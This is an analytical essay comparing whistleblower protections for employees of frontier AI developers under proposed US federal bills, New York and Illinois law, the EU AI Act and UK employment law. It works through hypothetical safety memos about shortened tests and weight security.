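House and Senate negotiators finished a joint text in December, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published it on 8 December. The committee said the text was based on the version it had reported on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. It didn't mention a version passed by the full Senate, which suggests that senators never voted on most of the amendments they had filed. In that case, the AI provision could be in the final text only if the House bill had a counterpart or the negotiators added it.

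They could have done so, because they often add provisions that neither chamber has voted on. Neither the committee's announcement nor the nine division headings in U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mention AI whistleblowers. The provision may still have survived, since the last division is called "Other Matters" and could easily include a short labour provision. The bill still needed final votes and the President's signature. Employees can rely on the amendment only if it appears in the Act as signed.

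### New duties, and so new violations

Unlike S. 1792, several other federal proposals would set rules for how developers test or secure a model, and employees could report their employer for breaking those rules. California's § 1102.5 already protects reports of federal violations, so it would cover these reports even if the bill creating the rules had no whistleblower section. In other states, employees would be protected only if the new law itself banned retaliation or if Congress also passed S. 1792, which covers breaches of federal law connected with AI.

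#### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to support it.

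The draft has its own section prohibiting retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues have more reservations about it than about S. 1792 or the defence amendment, but say all three get most of the basics right by using a reasonable belief test, protecting reports inside and outside the company, and barring forced arbitration.

U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines several terms more broadly than California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The draft counts any loss of control of a frontier model, any unauthorised access to its weights, and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified, and an employee who complained that managers were hiding such an incident could have cited a federal duty to report it. The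 draft keeps SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion for a catastrophic risk but drops its single-incident requirement, so harm spread over many incidents could count.

According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, large developers would also face audits twice a year by licensed private organisations and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The auditors would judge whether a company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, partly by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer who disagrees with the auditors about that would have only an opinion to report, but she could report a false statement if she knew that the company had given them four days of results from an unfinished test and called it complete.

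#### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the core of the draft, which covers frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the four, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, new language on containing models. A duty to contain models during testing would have helped an OpenAI engineer who warned in June that agents could escape, because she could have reported a violation instead of having to prove a specific danger.

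Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California has proposed the MONITOR Act, and another group has circulated a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows what else these proposals and the June draft would each do, and what an employee might then report.

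| Proposal | Distinctive duties or powers | What an employee might report |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Published frameworks, incident reports and private audits | A hidden loss of control, or false results given to an auditor |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Release of a model that the government has blocked |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Release without approval, or approval won with misleading results |
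| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evidence kept from the evaluators, or a broken growth limit |

The MONITOR Act would probably help most in the case of the release memo. A company that needs approval would have to give the government evidence that its model is safe, and lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime. If the company presented the shortened tests as full ones, the engineer could make a strong report of a violation. If it admitted that it had shortened them and the agency approved the release anyway, she would have only a disagreement to report.

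The revised FRONTIER Act would help her less, because the standards a company would have to violate don't exist. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others. That would give developers a reason to be careful, but liability normally begins only after someone has been harmed, so it wouldn't by itself make an early warning a report of a violation. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

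### Would federal law displace SB 53?

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause in the Great American AI Act draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the clause could override all three state laws on frontier developers, including California's, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the California and Illinois laws.

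DLA Piper's reading seems more likely. The clause's heading refers to state laws "regulating artificial intelligence model development", and a law that requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework fits that description well.

Even on that reading, preemption would affect the parts of California's protection differently. Section 1102.5, a general employment law that long predates frontier AI, would almost certainly survive. SB 53's duties on developers would be the most likely to be preempted. If Congress replaced them with a similar federal duty, an engineer in California could report a breach of that duty instead, and § 1102.5 would protect her as before. If Congress didn't replace them, skipping the two tests in the risk memo would no longer be a violation.

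That second possibility worried the whistleblower groups whose letter Transparency International U.S. (2025) published in December. They argued that preemption would remove state safety standards when Congress had none to replace them, leaving AI workers with fewer violations to report. The argument is strong against a bare ban on state laws but weaker against the June draft, which imposes duties of its own. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a sensible test in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

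It is hardest to predict whether a federal law would override SB 53's danger clause and anonymous reporting channel, because they regulate how developers treat their staff, not how they build models. *English v. General Electric* (1990) gives some reason to think they might survive. In that case, a laboratory technician said that her employer had punished her for reporting radioactive contamination at a nuclear fuel plant. Federal law governed nuclear safety and had its own whistleblower section, but the Supreme Court unanimously let her sue under state law too. Congress hadn't explicitly overridden such claims, though, and a new law that did so could block them. It would be safer for Congress to specify that state protections against retaliation remain in force.

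The newer proposals make this less urgent. According to Transformer, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

### Three gaps in the proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but find three weaknesses in S. 1792, the defence amendment and the June draft.

Sayidali and colleagues object first that the bills help only people who have already spoken up. S. 1792 would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but a company could still ask its staff to sign one that appears to forbid such reports. Many employees won't know that the agreement has no force. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO report from March which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting for this reason. The SEC can already punish companies for such agreements under Rule 21F-17. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, and one ended in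 an $18 million penalty. An AI version of the rule would need an agency to enforce it, and S. 1792 doesn't name one. The Commerce Department regulator proposed in the newer bills could enforce it.

The second gap concerns unpaid outsiders, such as academics and volunteers who probe models for weaknesses. The developer can withdraw the access they depend on, and S. 1792 covers only people who receive pay. Sayidali and colleagues are right about this gap, but the remedy is harder to design than they suggest. They compare the bills unfavourably with the SEC's programme, which rewards outsiders, but a reward doesn't stop a company from closing someone's account. An unpaid tester has no salary to recover, so a court would have to order the company to restore her access. The company could reply that she broke its terms of service, and sometimes that would be true. Congress could start with testers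 whom the developer has invited, because the company has already decided to trust them with access.

The third gap is equity. Staff at private AI companies often can't sell their shares except in sales that the company organises, which gives the company leverage over them even after they leave. S. 1792 would forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which may cover taking back shares or excluding a former employee from a sale, but no court has decided whether it does. Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence that names taking back equity as retaliation. Anthropic's listing in November has since made it easier for its staff to sell vested shares, so the problem is now worst at OpenAI and other private developers.

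### The case against protecting reports of danger

Critics can argue that protection for reports of danger has no clear limit. Employers can look up what the law forbids, but whether something is a "substantial and specific danger" depends on a judge's view of the facts. Decisions under the federal employment statutes partly answer this objection, since the Board and the Federal Circuit have developed workable questions for applying the phrase and have rejected vague complaints. Most large AI developers also hold federal contracts, so they are already subject to contractor statutes that use the same phrase.

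The answers can be slow and hard to predict. The Interior Department removed Chambers in 2004. The Board held that her statements weren't protected, the Federal Circuit disagreed, and the Board ordered her reinstatement only in 2011. This uncertainty probably hurts employees more than employers, because a company can afford seven years of litigation. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by writing the three questions from *Chambers* into the bill, with a few examples from AI.

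Trade secrets and dangerous technical details are a more serious concern. AI companies would have good reason to fear a law that let an engineer describe a model's most dangerous ability to a reporter. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling marshals' missions on overnight flights to save money on hotels, although it had just warned of a hijacking plot. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that he was still protected because the disclosure was prohibited by the agency's regulations and not by a statute.

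S. 1792 would not protect disclosures to the press or the public, and it covers only "lawful" acts. Its list of permitted recipients is still rather broad. An engineer could send details of a biological weapons test to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices may have no secure way to receive them and no one qualified to assess them. Congress solved a similar problem in 1998 by giving intelligence employees a route through an inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. A designated office for the most sensitive AI reports would resolve most of the security concern, as long as employees could still send everything else to the other recipients.

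The objection that applies most strongly to AI companies is that the proposals would turn routine disagreement into whistleblowing. Safety staff are employed to say when models may be dangerous, and colleagues regularly overrule them. If every overruled evaluator had a legal claim, managers might stop asking for written objections or stop hiring people who make them.

The same problem has come up in federal employment law. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that an Air Force employee's sincere belief that a new programme was gross mismanagement wasn't enough to protect his criticism of it. The test was whether a disinterested observer who knew the facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. In 2012 Congress added that a complaint about a lawful policy decision isn't protected unless the employee reasonably believes it reveals a violation, a substantial and specific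 danger, or another listed kind of serious wrongdoing.

Employees with legal protection can still be dismissed. Only about one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints brings the employee anything, and an employer can always win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of violations, though, and evaluators might bring more claims under a law that protects reports of danger, because they write about danger every day.

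S. 1792 has no equivalent of the 2012 rule on policy decisions, and adding one would take little protection away from whistleblowers. The bill already gives no claim to an engineer who merely thinks that four days of testing were too few, and the rule would not remove the claim of an engineer who could show that the model was getting better at attacking hospitals when managers stopped the test.

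## How do other US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat these reports?

New York and Illinois already protect employees who report a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. S. 1792 would give every American AI worker this protection. The European Union mostly protects reports of lawbreaking, but its AI Act puts such broad duties on developers that a dangerous shortcut often breaches them. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, but its employment law may protect an engineer who talks to an outside evaluator, which American law rarely does.

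### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice of her employer that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This protection doesn't depend on her job, so New York has no equivalent of California's "covered employee". The law also protects her if she threatens to report the practice or refuses to take part in it.

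The section's definition of an employee includes former employees and freelancers who have no employees of their own. It gives little protection to an evaluation firm's staff who report a dangerous model, because it only protects reports about their own employer's practices, and the model belongs to the developer.

Public bodies include every member of Congress and of the state legislature, and their staff. Before going to one, the employee must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would hide evidence or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception should often apply to a memo about shortened tests.

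An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement and compensation for lost wages, benefits "and other remuneration", which gives her a good argument for recovering lost equity. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully. The employer has a defence if it acted for some other reason. California law and Sarbanes-Oxley require "clear and convincing" proof of that, but this section doesn't. The court can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis.

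The danger clause is fairly new in its current form. Fisher Phillips' *New York Employers Must Prepare for Strengthened Whistleblower Protections* (2021) explains that until January 2022 an employee had to prove that her employer had actually broken the law. She therefore lost her case if she was mistaken, even if her mistake was reasonable. New York judges will probably look to federal rulings on the same phrase, which favour employees who can name a likely and imminent harm.

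#### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53. It imposes the same duties on safety frameworks and misleading statements, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

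The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It doesn't require an anonymous internal channel or forbid contracts that silence staff. These omissions matter less because the Act leaves rights under other laws intact, and section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects reports that an employer has broken any state statute. From January, any employee in New York who reports that her employer has broken its safety framework will be protected, whether or not she works on safety.

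New York's Section 740 may already protect an engineer in Manhattan who reports that her company has breached California's SB 53. The section covers violations of "any duly enacted federal, state or local statute", without limiting this to New York's own. No court seems to have decided whether it covers breaches of another state's law.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier-model bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start a year later (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

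The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly matches SB 53's. It fixes one oddity in SB 53 by letting covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives the companies' incident reports.

The Act doesn't require a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it until 2028. So in 2027, an engineer who reports two skipped tests may not be able to cite a violation of the Act unless the company also made a misleading statement.

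From 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has complied. But the auditor isn't on the list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report, so an employee who tells the auditor which records are missing has no clear protection under the Act. The OpenAI staff who dealt with METR were in a similar position.

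The Act's whistleblower section also seems hard to enforce. The Act's civil penalties cover breaches of frameworks, late incident reports and similar failures, but not retaliation, and it gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. SB 53, by contrast, lets a covered employee go to court.

A punished employee will therefore probably have to rely on the older Illinois Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place. Since 2025, that Act has protected employees in any job who report, in good faith, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, even if the danger is not catastrophic. As in New York, most of the protection comes from the general whistleblower statute.

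### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, people who made reports about the AI Act were not automatically protected from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

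The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, didn't change this. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). The AI Act's general start date stayed at 2 August.

A directive tells governments what laws to pass, so an employee normally sues under her own country's statute. All member states had adopted one by July 2025. But Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the Directive and the AI Act, warn that some countries may be slow to add AI Act violations. They also cite a 2024 European Commission report that found several national laws deficient in what they covered and how well they protected people. An employee could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly, but that argument is untested, so she should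 check the national statute before relying on it.

#### Who is protected, and for reporting what?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects former workers, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. The directive easily covers an evaluator employed by a testing firm, who is an awkward fit under every American law.

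The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope. "Breaches" include acts that defeat a rule's purpose without violating its wording, and the Directive also covers reports of breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely. An engineer who warns that a planned launch will break the law therefore has a clearer claim to protection than in California, where SB 53 refers to a developer that "has violated" the Act.

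Reporting a danger that breaks no law isn't enough, so protection depends on what the AI Act requires. The Act's most relevant duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider can be based anywhere, as long as it places the model on the EU market (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

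Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* summarises the duties. Each one can turn a safety complaint into a report of a breach:

- **Risk assessment.** An employee can report that the company never evaluated an obvious risk, even if it had never promised to.
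- **Incident reporting.** She can report that managers are concealing a serious incident from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- **Cybersecurity.** Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk is poorly protected. She doesn't need to show that anyone has stolen it.

The main doubt is whether risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of its models would qualify, which Koivula and Koch say is unclear. This is a serious gap because staff at frontier developers often use the strongest models for months before the public does.

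#### The Code of Practice

The word "adequate" is vague, but a voluntary Code of Practice makes it more specific. Providers of the most advanced models can use the Code's Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with Article 55 (European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

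Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories are supposed to go ahead only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. They also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days (BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This includes theft of the model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, whereas California, New York and Illinois require developers to report such a theft only if it causes death or injury.

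A signatory that ignores the Code doesn't automatically break the law. But it has told the regulator that it complies by following the Code, so an employee who sees it do otherwise has decent grounds to suspect a breach. An employee at Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, would have to argue from Article 55 itself.

Measure 8.3 of the Code calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and publishing that policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes. CSET adds that staff should be able to challenge decisions internally. Another example is not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, which would cover reports of dangers that break no rule. But these are only examples of good practice, and a dismissed engineer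 couldn't easily sue a company for failing to follow one.

#### Which channel comes first?

Under the Directive, an employee may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Governments must encourage people to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but they can't make it a condition of protection. New York's rule on reporting internally first is stricter. The Directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

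The Directive also protects some people who go public, which hardly any American law for private employees does. Article 15 protects employees who first report to the authorities and then go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Reporting only to the company doesn't meet this condition, although Koivula and Koch's summary suggests that it might. Article 15 also protects employees who go public without reporting first, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little in the particular circumstances.

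Suppose an engineer in Dublin learns, three days before a model's release, that it can help an amateur make a pathogen and that managers have suppressed the evaluation. She would have a fair case for protection if she went to a newspaper. An engineer who has only a general concern that AI is advancing too fast would not be protected, because she has not found a breach.

Telling a trusted evaluator in private probably falls outside the Directive's categories, unless the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports. An outside research group isn't an authority, and a confidential conversation doesn't make anything public.

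#### The burden of proof

If a company fires an employee after her report, she only has to show that she made a report covered by the Directive and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the company was retaliating, unless the company proves that it had properly justified grounds for firing her.

Trevor Murray lost his verdict against UBS over proof of causation, which a court applying this rule would have started by presuming in his favour. The presumption doesn't help an employee whose report falls outside the Directive, so a company's lawyers have good reason to dispute whether the report is covered rather than causation.

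#### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can report anonymously in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Three designated staff members receive the reports (AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). According to eucrim, the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three to six months.

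The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so the employee keeps her protection. It is less clear whether she would still be protected if she went public after the AI Office missed its deadline, because the Directive's deadlines bind national authorities. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended a channel with equal rights on this point.

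The tool is also open to reports that the law does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", but Article 87 protects only reports of infringements. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has to rely mostly on her anonymity.

She should also choose the right form, because the AI Office's two other channels, for complaints by customers and the public, both require a name. PPC Land found that the AI Office keeps files from one of these channels for ten years and that the company complained about can see the file.

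The office can, however, act on what it learns. Since August it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

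### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects their UK workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

One category is information tending to show that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger doesn't have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties, be "specific" or result from a broken rule. The word "likely" may make the test harder to meet, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it, in a neighbouring category, as meaning more probable than not. But the engineer only has to think that people will probably be in danger, not that they will probably be hurt. For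 example, a bridge with missing bolts endangers everyone who crosses it, even if it will most likely stand for years.

Another category in the Act is the breach of a legal obligation under any country's law. So if DeepMind broke its SB 53 framework in California or Article 55 in the EU, an engineer in London could report the breach to her manager and be protected under British law. S. 1792 would give her colleague in Seattle less protection.

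#### Who may hear it in Britain?

The conditions get stricter the further outside the company a worker reports. A worker who tells her employer needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. A disclosure to a lawyer for advice is also protected. She may also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has listed for a given subject. For that, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within that body's remit.

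No body on the list seems to focus on frontier AI. The Information Commissioner covers personal data and Ofcom covers online safety. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, isn't a regulator and doesn't appear to be listed.

Among the prescribed bodies, the closest fit is the Health and Safety Executive and local councils, which cover dangers to the public that arise from people's work. Councils normally enforce safety law in offices, so if an engineer in King's Cross thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon, her official recipient may be Camden Council. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for any subject that another listed body covers, so writing to her MP is probably the better choice.

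A worker may also tell anyone else, including an evaluator or a journalist, under stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain. She must normally have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person already, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did. If no prescribed person exists for the subject, a reasonable fear that the company would hide the evidence also meets this condition. The disclosure must also be reasonable, and the tribunal will consider who received it. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she does not need to have reported it elsewhere first.

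This would have changed the legal position of someone like Tomek Korbak. Suppose a London engineer tells managers that the company's account of a breach leaves out important incidents. They ignore her, so she tells the evaluator the company hired to investigate. She has a good claim to protection, especially if the evaluator has agreed to keep the information confidential. Her disclosure would be much harder to defend if she made it in a post on X instead.

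The Act also makes any agreement void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, which includes exit agreements.

#### What a worker can recover

Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no upper limit, and the employee needs no minimum period of service. Within seven days of the dismissal, she can also ask a tribunal to keep her contract in force until the hearing.

The UK has a stricter test of causation for dismissal than the other jurisdictions. An employee's disclosure must be the only or principal reason for her dismissal, so she loses if the company had a bigger reason, even if the disclosure played a part. If the company instead demoted her or withheld a bonus, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the decision (*Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, 2011). It seems backwards that the more serious punishment is harder to challenge. The usual deadline for a claim has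 been three months, but Parliament voted in 2025 to extend it to six, so she would need to check which applies.

### The three memos in Albany, Brussels and London

For each place, the table assumes that the engineer works there under a local contract, for a large developer whose model is on sale in the EU. She sends each memo to her manager.

| | New York, from January 2027 | European Union | United Kingdom |
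|---|---|---|---|
| Risk memo | Protected, because the company broke its framework | Probably protected, though less clearly for monitoring of internal use | Protected, as a report of a breach of foreign law |
| Release memo | Weak without a dangerous result | Arguable, because the evaluation may have been inadequate | Arguable on the same ground, or as a danger |
| Security memo | Protected if the framework promised tighter controls | Probably protected, because security must be adequate | Probably protected, as a report of a breach of EU law |

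The release memo is the clearest example of the difference. In New York, as in California, the company decides how long to test when it writes its framework, and the engineer in the example can't point to a broken promise. In the EU, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, whatever the company has promised. She can argue that a test cut short because a rival has launched doesn't meet that standard. The Code supports her argument, because signatories should give their evaluators adequate resources and her team ran out of time.

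The company could reply that four days were enough for a competent team, and it might be right. She would still have protection if her belief was reasonable, and she would have good grounds for it if she had seen results change between the fourth day and the tenth. Employers will object that they can't plan around a duty this vague, but the AI Office can make it clearer by publishing guidance. Letting each developer set its own standard would encourage developers to promise less.

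How the security memo is treated depends on the same point. New York lets the company choose its own protections. In the EU, 400 people with access and a log that nobody reads look inadequate on their face, and the Code asks signatories to control and monitor access to the weights.

The UK provides similar protection because its whistleblower law also covers breaches of foreign law. A British engineer can cite the EU's duties if the model is on sale in the EU, although no court seems to have applied this foreign-law clause to AI. If the company kept the model off the EU market, she would have to rely on SB 53 or on the danger itself.

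An engineer in San Francisco may use the AI Office's tool, AIWI confirms, and Article 55 binds her employer. But the Directive doesn't protect people whose contracts fall outside EU law, and California's § 1102.5 covers breaches of state and federal law, not European law. If she and a colleague in Dublin sent the AI Office the same report, the company would have to justify dismissing the colleague, while she might have no claim unless the conduct she reported also broke an American law.
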